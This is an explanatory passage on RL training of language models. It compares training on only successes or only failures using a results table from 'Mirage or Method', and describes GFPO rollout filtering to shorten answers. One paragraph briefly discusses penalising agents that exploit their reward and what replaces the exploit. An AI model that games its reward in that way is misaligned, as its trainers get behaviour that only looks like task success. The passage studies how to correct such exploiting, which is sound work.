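In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified *DAPO*'s algorithm to mask either the failures or the successes in each group, so that they could compare the training signal from each. They trained two models on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that both models almost always failed at first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

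| Training signal | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Successes and failures | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Successes only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Failures only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

On mathematics, training on only the successes or only the failures recovered most of the gain from training on both. On the puzzles, training on only the successes achieved more than half of the full gain, while training on only the failures improved neither model.

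Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's existing abilities match the task. The formula at the start of this section suggests a more specific reason. With a baseline equal to the pass rate $p$, training on successes gives an expected update of $(1-p)\nabla p$, and training on failures gives $p\nabla p$. Both point towards a higher pass rate, but at a pass rate of 1.5%, failures supply only 1.5% of the useful update. The rest of what they contribute is noise, because pushing the model away from one wrong answer mostly moves it towards other wrong answers.

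This also fits the Llama results on mathematics better. Wu and colleagues class Llama and mathematics as a poor match, but training on failures worked about as well as training on successes. The model already solved about a third of the problems, so its failures could supply a substantial part of the update.

The same limit applies to penalties for unwanted behaviour. A penalty makes the behaviour less likely, but what replaces it depends on what the agent can already do. Exploits will mostly give way to honest successes if the agent often succeeds honestly, and to ordinary failures if it rarely succeeds. Ordinary failures are still an improvement, but the agent needs successes to reinforce if it is to learn the task.

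### Keeping the shorter answers

Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) controls answer length by selecting which sampled answers to train on. *Sample More to Think Less* introduced the method, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out its steps. The trainer samples a larger group than usual, ranks the answers by length or by reward per token, and keeps only the top $k$. It computes advantages within that subset and gives the other answers an advantage of 0.

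According to *Sample More to Think Less* (2025), models trained on filtered rollouts reasoned about as well as those trained with GRPO but wrote shorter answers. Ranking rollouts by reward per token shortened answers the most. The paper calls this selection "implicit reward shaping" because it changes behaviour without adding a length penalty to the reward.

The filter works largely by removing a pressure towards longer answers. Suppose two of four short answers are correct, and three of four long ones. GRPO gives the long answers a total advantage of +0.5 and the short ones −0.5, so answers get longer. If the trainer keeps only the four short answers, their advantages add up to zero and the long answers have no effect. This update neither rewards length nor directly penalises it. Dropping suits cases like this, where the unwanted behaviour spreads mainly because training reinforces it.

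Ranking agent rollouts by length alone could remove the most useful ones. If only thorough attempts solve a task, the shortest rollouts will all be failures, and the trainer will discard every success and keep a zero-variance group. Ranking by reward per token avoids this under pass/fail rewards, because any success ranks above every failure. But if a group contains $k$ or more successes, the trainer keeps only successes, and the advantages are again zero.
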